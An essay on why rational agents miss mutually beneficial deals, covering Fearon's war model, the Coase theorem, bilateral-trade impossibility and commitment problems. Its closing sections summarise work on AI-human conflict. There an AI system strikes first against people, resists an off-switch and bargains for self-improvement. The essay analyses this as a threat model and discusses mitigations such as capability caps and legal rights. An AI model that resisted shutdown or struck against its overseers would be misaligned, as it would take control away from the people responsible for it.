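# Why rational agents miss mutually beneficial deals, and whether advanced AI agents would do the same

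## Why it is a puzzle that rational agents miss deals

A bargaining failure occurs when parties who could all gain from an agreement don't reach one, or when they settle on terms that they all like less than others they could have had. Strikes, lawsuits and wars are common examples. In a strike, the firm loses output and the workers lose wages, usually before agreeing to a contract that the two sides could have signed on the first day. Two companies that take a dispute to trial both pay lawyers, and one ends up paying the other a sum it could have paid at the start. Economists and political scientists have long tried to explain such waste. More recently, researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have asked whether AI systems would bargain any better.

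In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who weigh the costs of war correctly, and expect to bear them, would still fight. If fighting destroys value, some division of what is at stake ought to leave both sides better off than fighting would, so it is puzzling that they fail to find one. Fearon set aside two kinds of war that are easier to explain: those a leader starts out of anger or confusion, and those in which soldiers and taxpayers bear the cost while the leader enjoys the benefits.

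A rational agent, in the narrow sense used here, maximises expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number according to how much it likes that outcome. For each choice, it averages these numbers, weighting them by probability, and it takes the choice with the highest average. Such an agent may be selfish, generous or cruel.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to it. Gains from trade are what the parties could gain together by reaching a deal. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is inefficient if such a change is available.

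### A prize of 100 and the cost of fighting

Fearon's model of war makes the puzzle precise. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole territory, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. A split of 60 to 40, for example, gives each side 10 more than it expects from war.

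In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs. The balance of power moves the range up or down without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range shifts to between 80% and 100% of the prize, and B should concede more.

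The same arithmetic applies to lawsuits. A plaintiff who has a 60 percent chance of winning 100 in court and would pay 10 in legal fees should accept any settlement above 50. The defendant expects to lose 60 and pay 10 in fees, so should be willing to pay up to 70.

Given this result, several familiar explanations of war fail. One is that each side expected to gain more by fighting than it would lose. Even if both sides expected this, it does not explain why they did not take a settlement worth more than the fight. Another is that no world government exists to stop states from using force. Fearon grants that this matters, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would choose to fight when a deal would leave both sides better off.

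The bargaining range depends on three assumptions, and each gives a possible way out of the puzzle.

In the model, both sides accept a single true probability of victory. If instead A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will insist on at least 50 and B on at least 60, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, replies that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational agents who disagree must know different things. Pooling what they know would reveal a deal that both prefer, so we still need to explain why they don't share it.

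The model also assumes that neither side likes risk. Agents who dislike risk have a wider bargaining range, and they prefer some peaceful split to a fair fight even when fighting has no costs. If both sides like risk, the range can disappear. Suppose each side values a share by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. With the same odds and costs, A now needs about 71 out of 100 to stay at peace and B needs about 55, which is together more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, because a leader who did would be willing to keep betting the state until it was lost.

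Finally, the parties must be able to divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. But the parties can often add money or concessions on other issues, and where they cannot, they can draw lots. Powell (2006) argued on these lines that indivisibility still leaves a bargaining range. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, restates Powell's case with a war simulator that both countries trust. In the example above, a draw that gives A the whole territory with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 for a real war. However, the loser of the draw can still fight, and will be tempted to unless something holds it to the result. So indivisibility seems to be less a separate cause of missed deals than a case where the parties need a way to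 make promises binding.

Fearon concluded that two mechanisms can explain why rational parties fail to reach a deal: private information that they have reason to misrepresent, and an inability to commit to the deal. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a particular coin toss came up heads.

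### Beforehand and afterwards

"They should have made a deal" can mean that one side should have accepted a particular offer, or that the two sides should have found an offer both would accept. Suppose B offers A a share of 45. A is right to refuse because war is worth 50 to it, so the offer looked bad beforehand (*ex ante*, in the economists' term). The puzzle is why B did not go on to offer 55.

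Now suppose they fight and A wins. A gains the territory, worth 100, but loses 10 in the fighting, so it ends with 90, and B ends with −10. A has no reason to regret turning down 60, but the outcome is still inefficient afterwards (*ex post*), because both sides would have been better off if B had handed over all of the territory, or even 95 percent of it, without a battle. The same is true with the roles reversed if B wins, because the two sides could have agreed to the war's final result in advance and avoided the losses from fighting.

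Fearon argues that the range between 50 and 70 exists because both sides know before the war that fighting will bring them losses whatever the outcome. On his account, even wars that leaders wanted are puzzling, unless the leaders enjoyed fighting for its own sake. He was arguing against a common view among historians that only the wars leaders blundered into are puzzling.

An agent can also refuse a deal for good reasons and learn later that the deal was worth taking. For example, a union that overestimates a firm's profits may strike, then learn from the strike that the firm's first offer was all it could afford. Both sides lose weeks of income, even though the union reasoned correctly from what it knew.

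Clifton uses the *ex post* sense in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a UK charity that studies conflict between AI systems. The essay defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for all parties than some other outcome open to them. Clifton concedes that this definition covers a slightly wasteful compromise as well as a catastrophe.

### What the Coase theorem leads one to expect

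Economists have their own version of the puzzle, which starts from the expectation that people will make mutually beneficial deals. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray onto his land. The farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, for a profit of $2. The cattle trample $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. The farmer would leave the land fallow for anything above $2, and the cattle-raiser would pay anything below $3 for this. The bargaining range is therefore $2 to $3, the gains from trade are $1, and Coase expected the two to make a deal.

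His more surprising claim was that the law makes no difference to how many cattle there are. Suppose a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way he keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3, though who pays whom depends on the law.

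George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts dozens of statements of it, many of them inconsistent with one another. In a version he regards as logically valid, rational agents who can transact at no cost will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) explains that the claim that they will also reach the *same* allocation, whoever starts with the rights, needs further assumptions, including that an extra dollar matters equally to a party whether it is rich or poor. The efficiency claim also assumes that the rights are defined clearly enough to be traded.

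Taken at face value, the theorem suggests that rational agents miss deals only when finding the other party, drafting terms or enforcing them costs more than the deal is worth. How much this claim explains depends on what counts as a transaction cost. If the term covers anything that stops a deal, the theorem is true by definition and explains nothing; Medema records that critics have called it a tautology. If the term covers only the time and expense of negotiating, the theorem is a bold claim and quite possibly false.

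Coase noted that the payment between $2 and $3 would depend on how shrewdly the two men bargained, and that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract more money. He treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the long-run outcome unchanged. But if the farmer holds out for $2.90 and the cattle-raiser will not go above $2.10, they have no deal, and each may have a sensible reason for holding out. According to Medema, Coase meant the frictionless case as a convenient fiction and gave about two-thirds of the article to a world in which coordination is costly.

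### The prisoner's dilemma

A much simpler game shows how a deal can fail even when bargaining is free and nobody hides anything. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Political scientists have used this game to model arms races, in which both countries build weapons although both would prefer that neither did.

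Both players defecting is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it is inefficient. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. When players have private information, game theorists use a version called Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy then specifies what to do for every piece of private information it might hold, and it must do best on average given the player's beliefs about what the others know. Rationality alone does not guarantee either kind of equilibrium, as Clifton points out in the essay on AGIs. An agent can respond perfectly to what it expects the other party to do, even when that expectation is wrong.

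Suppose now that the two players can talk for as long as they like before choosing, and each promises to cooperate. The promises don't change the payoffs, so if one player keeps the promise, the other still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Clifton's agenda separates two incentives to defect in such games: greed, the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator (here 5 − 3 = 2), and fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too (here 1 − 0 = 1). If a court-enforced contract imposes a fine of more than 2 for defecting, the fine outweighs either incentive, and each player cooperates out of self-interest.

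*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses this to argue against relying on Coase. In its model, each firm that automates reduces demand for all the other firms, and automating remains every firm's best move however easily they can negotiate, so the paper concludes that the obstacle is the firms' incentives rather than the cost of negotiating. A defender of the theorem could answer that enforcement would also be free in a world without transaction costs, so the firms could make a binding agreement. That answer seems right to me for two firms in an oversimplified model like the one above. With many firms, the paper argues that no agreement among all of them would hold, and Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

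### Why AI agents revive the question

Software agents that search, negotiate and sign contracts for people could greatly reduce the cost of bargaining, which would provide something like a test of the optimistic reading of Coase. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting but also to create frictions such as congestion and obscure pricing, and they treat the net effect as an empirical question. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents following their instructions to the letter, in thousands of negotiations at once, may deadlock even where a deal would suit everyone. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests a remedy in which agents built on language models write and carry out their own contracts in a bargaining task. Talk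 alone would not have helped the players in the prisoner's dilemma, however, and Clifton's agenda for CLR considers other ways in which machines may differ from people: how credibly they can commit themselves, whether they can rewrite themselves or build successors, and how well they can model one another. The agenda also gives a reason to care about the answer early, since the losses from failed bargains may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties.

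## A buyer and a seller who hide what a good is worth to them

The first of Fearon's two mechanisms, private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, is easiest to see in an ordinary sale. Suppose a woman has a piano worth 40 to her, and a man would pay up to 60 for it. Any price between 40 and 60 would suit them both, but neither knows the other's figure. If he admits he would pay 60, she will ask for 59, and if she admits she would take 40, he will offer 41. So she says she couldn't sell for less than 55, he says he can't pay more than 45, and they may well fail to make a deal.

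Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no procedure solves the problem, whether it uses sealed bids, more rounds of offers or a mediator.

### What the theorem rules out

In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to them and regards the other's value as a random draw from some range. The draws are independent, and every value in each range is possible. The ranges overlap, so sometimes the buyer values the object more and sometimes the seller does. Both are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

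Ideally, a trading procedure would have these properties:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and otherwise stays where it is.
- Taking part is voluntary: a party that knows its own value, but not the other's, does not expect to lose by joining in.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.
- The procedure works for self-interested parties, who will exaggerate if it pays. In technical terms, their behaviour forms a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

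The theorem is that no procedure has all four.

There are endlessly many ways to bargain, so the proof can't check them one by one. By the revelation principle, every bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which both parties tell the truth about their values, so the proof only has to cover truthful procedures. In the equivalent, a broker asks each party in private for its value, then does on its behalf what a party with that value would have done in the original procedure. If either party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if its value were different, which would mean it wasn't playing its best strategy there.

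The rest of the proof calculates how much the buyer and seller must receive in total to report their values honestly. In the standard example, each party's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object always goes to whoever values it more, the gains from trade average 1/6 per pair, counting pairs with no worthwhile trade as zero.

Under such a procedure, a buyer with value 0.7 gets the object 70 percent of the time, because that is how often the seller's value is lower. A buyer with value 0.8 who claimed 0.7 would get the object equally often and pay the same, but it would be worth 0.1 more to him each time. He will therefore lie unless he expects to gain at least 0.07 more from telling the truth than the buyer with value 0.7 does. If we add up such steps from zero, a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By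 the same reasoning, sellers must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Each pair must therefore expect at least 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the difference.

The broker could spend that subsidy by charging the buyer the value the seller reports and paying the seller the value the buyer reports. Neither can improve their price by lying, so both tell the truth. But on every sale, the broker loses as much as the trade creates. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, for example, the broker takes in 0.3 and pays out 0.7.

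### What the best procedure loses

Myerson and Satterthwaite found that, without a subsidy, the best procedure for this example allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They also considered a profit-seeking broker who controls the only channel for trade. This broker allows trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. The shares and gains below follow from these cut-offs.

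| Procedure | Smallest gap at which the parties trade | Worthwhile trades made | Average gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (needs a subsidy) | 0 | all | 1/6 |
| Best voluntary procedure | 1/4 | 9 in 16 | 9/64 (84% of 1/6) |
| Profit-maximising broker | 1/2 | 1 in 4 | 1/12 (50% of 1/6) |

Even the best procedure misses 7 in 16 worthwhile trades. The missed trades are the smaller ones, worth about 0.12 each on average, compared with 0.5 for the trades that go ahead, so only 16 percent of the possible value is lost.

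A simple game studied by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In equilibrium, a seller with value *c* writes ⅔*c* + ¼ and a buyer with value *v* writes ⅔*v* + 1/12. If the piano is worth 0.4 to its owner and 0.6 to the buyer, the owner writes about 0.52 and the buyer writes about 0.48, so they don't trade.

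She asks for more than 0.4 because a small exaggeration always gains her more than it loses her. If she raises her asking price by 0.02 from an honest one, the sale price rises by 0.01 in every sale that still happens. She loses only the sales to buyers whose offers fell within that 0.02 gap, and she would have made almost nothing on those. The buyer has the same reason to offer less than the good is worth to him.

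Greater intelligence would not help these two, because the theorem already assumes that both work out their best strategies perfectly. The 84 percent is the most that any self-interested traders, including language-model agents, can achieve in this setting, though traders who were honest about what the good is worth to them could do better.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. A fixed price of 2 then works perfectly, because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller who values the object at 1 and a buyer who values it at 3, and both accept. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, for instance because the seller's value is below 0.4 and the buyer's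 is above 0.6.

In the standard example, the buyer and seller could cover the subsidy themselves if they signed up before either learned what the object was worth to them. Each could pay the broker a fee of 1/12 and still expect to come out 1/12 ahead. But a buyer who then learned that his value was only 0.2 would expect to gain 0.02 from trading, which is less than the fee, so he would refuse to pay if he still had the choice.

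The model also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whatever else it has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible. In a later version, they argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough to make it possible, even when the parties hide a lot from each other. They also report, from earlier work, that inefficiency fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem is therefore most worrying when two parties can deal only with each other, as is often true of two states or two powerful AI systems in a dispute.

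### A larger demand and a risk of war

Like the piano's owner, a party that makes threats can seek better terms only by accepting a greater chance of no deal. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Both know that A would have a 50% chance of winning a war and that the war would cost A 10. The war would cost B either 5 or 30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

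War is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A. It is worth 45 to a tough B, whose cost is 5, and 20 to a soft B, whose cost is 30. A tough B will therefore accept any demand up to 55, and a soft B will accept any demand up to 80. A has no reason to demand an amount between 55 and 80, because a tough B would fight over it and a soft B would accept 80.

If A demands 55, it gets 55 for certain. If it demands 80, it has an even chance of getting 80 or a war worth 40 to A, for an average of 60. So A demands 80, which on average leaves A 5 better off and B 12.5 worse off than if A had demanded 55.

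Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give an exact rule for when A should take the risk. Their model hides B's strength instead of its costs, but the same calculation applies here. A should take the risk as long as it thinks the chance of facing a tough B is below a certain threshold. That threshold is the gap between the two demands (25) divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' costs in a war with a tough B (25 + 10 + 5 = 40), which gives 62.5 percent. If war cost A more than 20, it would settle for 55. Fearon proves a similar result for a B whose cost could be any value in a range. As long as A's own costs are small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

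Unlike in the piano example, everyone here knows that a deal is better than fighting. A mediator who always proposed an even split would always succeed, because 50 is more than A or either kind of B expects from war. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, show more generally that if the costs of war are the only thing hidden, some procedures never lead to war. In such a procedure, the terms can't depend on what the parties claim about their costs. A prefers to make its own demand here, because it expects 60 from doing so. The war in this example therefore comes from B's secret together with A's power to set the terms.

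Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose instead that B is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. Only B knows which it is, and war costs each side 5. A strong B won't accept less than 75. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give a weak B just as much, because a weak B could copy whatever a strong one said and did. That leaves A with at most 25. But A doesn't know which B it faces, so it expects 50 − 5 = 45 from war and refuses. No procedure can guarantee peace here unless war costs each side at least 15, or an outsider adds 20 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay consider the general case, in which both sides may have secrets, and prove that every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war when strength is hidden and war costs little.

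### Why talk does not help

A tough B gains nothing by telling A that war would cost it only 5. If A believed this, it would demand 55 instead of 80, but then a soft B would say the same thing to keep 45 instead of 20. Because both kinds of B would make the same announcement, A learns nothing from it and still demands 80. Fearon proves that announcements that don't directly affect payoffs make no difference in this kind of game. Unless A picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same. He notes that talk can matter in some other bargaining games, for example by showing that a party is serious about negotiating.

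Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

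Sometimes a party has an incentive to hide its strength instead of exaggerating it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a plan based on it. Boasting about its army would not have convinced the Russians, and revealing the plan might have ruined it. Clifton suggests that a party in this position reveal its secret only once the other side has bound itself not to exploit it. States can rarely arrange this, but software agents might be able to if they can inspect each other's code.

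### Strikes and other costly signals

A party that can't prove its position with words can sometimes prove it by accepting a loss. On Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if sending it involves a loss that would deter a bluffer.

Suppose a firm's workers bring in either 100 or 40 a year, with equal chance, and only the firm knows which. The union can make one wage demand now and, if the firm refuses, another after a three-month strike. If the union first demands 55 a year, a firm that brings in 40 has to refuse. A firm that brings in 100 could pretend to be poor, wait out the strike, and then pay wages at a rate of 40 a year. It would keep 60 a year for nine months, which comes to 45. It would also keep 45 by accepting the first demand, so it gains nothing by pretending.

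The union can therefore conclude that a firm that holds out for three months is poor, and it lowers its demand to 40. It collects 55 from a rich firm and 30 from a poor one (nine months at a rate of 40), an average of 42.5, compared with 40 if it had asked for 40 at the start. A one-month strike would not have shown that the firm was poor, because a rich firm could have sat it out and kept 55, more than it keeps by settling at once.

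The strike is still a waste, because a poor firm and its union would both have been better off agreeing on 35 on the first day. But at that point the firm had no way to show that it was poor, unless it opened its books and the union trusted the accounts.

Fearon lists other costly signals that states can send, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that a leader would suffer for breaking. Some of these work because they create a real risk of war, which a bluffing state would not want to run. So a signal meant to prevent a war by miscalculation can also start one. Fearon adds that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show others that it is hard to subdue.

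### Does war require a mistake?

One might object that rational parties would have made a deal, so someone in these stories must have misjudged the situation. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do so well in a war that no settlement satisfies both.

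Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem seems to rule this out for rational agents. If two agents start from the same prior beliefs and then learn different things, their estimates of an event's probability must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If the estimates differed, each agent would treat the other's as evidence and revise its own.

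Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, applied similar reasoning to war. They assumed that war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and that both sides can see it coming. They then found no equilibrium in which rational states fight because of mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar replied that these assumptions let either side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their own model, one state offers terms that the other can reject, and war occurs exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

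Part of this dispute is about what "optimistic" means. Slantchev and Tarar count a state as optimistic if it thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough to make the gamble worthwhile. By that standard, A is optimistic in the example with the prize of 100, because it puts the chance of a tough B at 50 percent, below the threshold of 62.5 percent. But A's estimate is exactly right, A and B agree that each would win half the time, and B knows its own costs. They still fight half the time, even though neither is mistaken about anything.

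Aumann's theorem does not rule this out. A assigns a probability of 0.5 to B being tough, while B knows whether it is. These estimates differ, but they are not common knowledge, because A doesn't know B's estimate and B has no believable way to share it.

Real wars may involve more error than this example. Fearon points out that if hidden strength were a common cause of war, leaders who met firm resistance should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He concludes that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets. More capable reasoners might avoid those disagreements, but they would still face A's choice between demanding 55 and 80.

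In this example, B's secret explains why A gambles on demanding 80, but not why A goes to war after B refuses. By then A knows that B is tough, and both would prefer an even split to fighting. But if B expected A to back down after a refusal, a soft B would refuse as well, and A would gain nothing by demanding 80. The large demand benefits A only if A can bind itself to fight, or if refusing does enough harm to deter a soft B, as the three-month strike deterred the rich firm.

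## A strong party that expects to become weaker

In Fearon's other mechanism, two parties can know everything about each other's strength, costs and aims and still fight, because one of them can't bind itself to keep a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that secrets are better at explaining how wars start than why they last. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows how strong and determined the other is, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

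### Two years with 100 to divide in each

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, A wins with probability 0.8. If they fight next year instead, A's chance drops to 0.2, because B is quickly growing stronger. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes everything not yet divided, so the winner of a war this year gets all 200. Both sides know all of this.

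War this year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B. To keep the peace, B can give A all of this year's 100, but A also needs at least 50 next year. By then war would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to B, so B would rather fight than leave A more than 30. Peace therefore gives A at most 130, so A attacks this year.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 150 | 30 |
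| The best peace for A that B would keep | 130 | 70 |
| A binding split | 160 | 40 |

If B could bind itself to give A 100 this year and 60 next year, each side would get 10 more than it expects from war. But next year B would have 40 if it kept its promise and at least 70 if it didn't, and A can work this out in advance.

Powell's general rule is that the parties fight if the rising side gains more by waiting than peace would save. B can secure 30 by fighting this year and 70 by fighting next year, so waiting gains it 40. Peace saves only 20, the two sides' combined costs of war. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.4 instead of 0.2, B would gain exactly 20 by waiting, and A would be just willing to keep the peace.

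In this model, A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, which is how Fearon describes the declining side's motive, and not because it fears a later attack by B. A has no doubts about B's motives, and the two agree on who would win, so Blainey's account of war as a disagreement about strength does not apply. Fearon adds that A also has a commitment problem, because it might not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. That commitment would not be enough to prevent war here, because the figure of 130 is already based on A getting the best terms that B would accept next year.

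B, however, can save the deal by giving up some of its future strength. If it limits its growth so that each side would have an equal chance of winning a war next year, war would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to B, and B could be trusted to hand over 60. The split of 160 to 40 would then hold without a court, and B would be better off than if it had not limited its growth. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European diplomatic practice of states that gained territory letting their rivals make compensating gains.

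Fearon's main example is again 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to press its interests there, and Austria would have had to accept this. Fearon thinks the German leaders' fear made them more willing to risk war. He does not think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

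It is less clear how often power shifts fast enough to start a war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. In the example, A's chance of winning has to fall by more than 40 percentage points in a year to cause a war. Ordinary economic growth doesn't shift power that quickly, though a new weapon might.

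### Concessions, first strikes and indivisible prizes

Sometimes the deal itself would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon showed that such a war need not happen if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, because the weaker side can then concede a little at a time. War can break out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds suddenly. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of what the two sides are fighting over, the jump must be fairly large to cause a war.

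Power can also depend on who attacks first. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, war destroys value worth 10 to each side, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Attacking first is worth 60 to either side, so each needs at least 60 to refrain, and no split of 100 gives both that much. If A attacks, A expects 60 and B expects 20, so both would have preferred a binding split of 70 for A and 30 for B. But if nothing enforced that split, B would attack first, because it expects 60 from doing so. In general, no split holds without enforcement when the advantage of attacking first (here 70 − 30 = 40) is larger than the total value war destroys (here 20). Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a side that negotiates now gives the other a chance to attack first later.

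Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. In many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Still, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages shrink the set of deals that would hold, which makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

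The draw for an indivisible territory described earlier has the same problem. War is still worth 30 to B after it loses the draw, so B would rather fight than accept the result, unless losing leaves it too weak. Powell compares such a draw to arbitration, which saves the parties little if the loser can still go to court. Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, but they presumably had ways of dealing with a family that ignored the result.

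Powell adds a case in which the balance of power is steady but expensive to maintain. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and each must spend 15 a year on weapons to deter the other. Two years of peace leave each side with 100 − 30 = 70. A war this year that removes the need for those weapons is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to each side. Both would do better still if they disarmed and kept 100 each, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war.

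### Humans as the declining party

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to future AI systems that reason strategically, are roughly as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have no reason to bargain with people.

In this setting, humanity is in A's position. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and developers have financial reasons to use more. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems also help build better AI systems, which could make progress much faster. People who expected to lose control might attack while they could still win, and an AI system that expected such an attack might strike first.

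Goldstein also argues that humans and AI systems would be negotiating over power itself, as Finland and the Soviet Union were. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins a right to improve itself becomes stronger. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would cause a limited shift in power. This seems too pessimistic, because bargaining can handle limited shifts. In the two-year example, A keeps the peace as long as its chance of winning stays at 0.4 or above. Goldstein cites Fearon's result about gradual change and concludes that sudden jumps in ability may be among the most dangerous changes. So his case depends heavily on how much stronger AI systems could become before people had time to renegotiate.

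Goldstein treats the opacity of AI systems as a separate problem, closer to the private information problem in the previous section. Developers have little insight into how a model forms its plans, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a conflict from its test scores. He expects the two sides to disagree about the odds, because AI systems may analyse evidence differently, people may be overconfident, and both may bluff. This disagreement can prevent a deal, whereas uncertainty alone would not, since two equally uncertain parties can still agree on the odds. Opacity also makes commitment harder, because people who can't tell what an AI system is planning can't easily check that it intends to keep a promise.

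To reduce the risk, Goldstein proposes measuring capabilities better, capping their growth and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap would work much as it did for B above. Unlike Germany in 1914, people are building the rising power themselves and could in principle stop. However, a company or country that stops alone may fall behind another that doesn't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that rival states face the same commitment problem with each other, and that this creates a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

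### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a legal remedy. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does.

A human promise not to attack would not change this. *Beyond Control*, which summarises Salib and Goldstein's argument, questions whether people would keep a burdensome promise when it mattered most, and warns that a slight shift in the balance of power could end the peace. In an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they also expect little effect from a right not to be needlessly harmed, which the law already gives to some animals. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong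 them, as corporations can.

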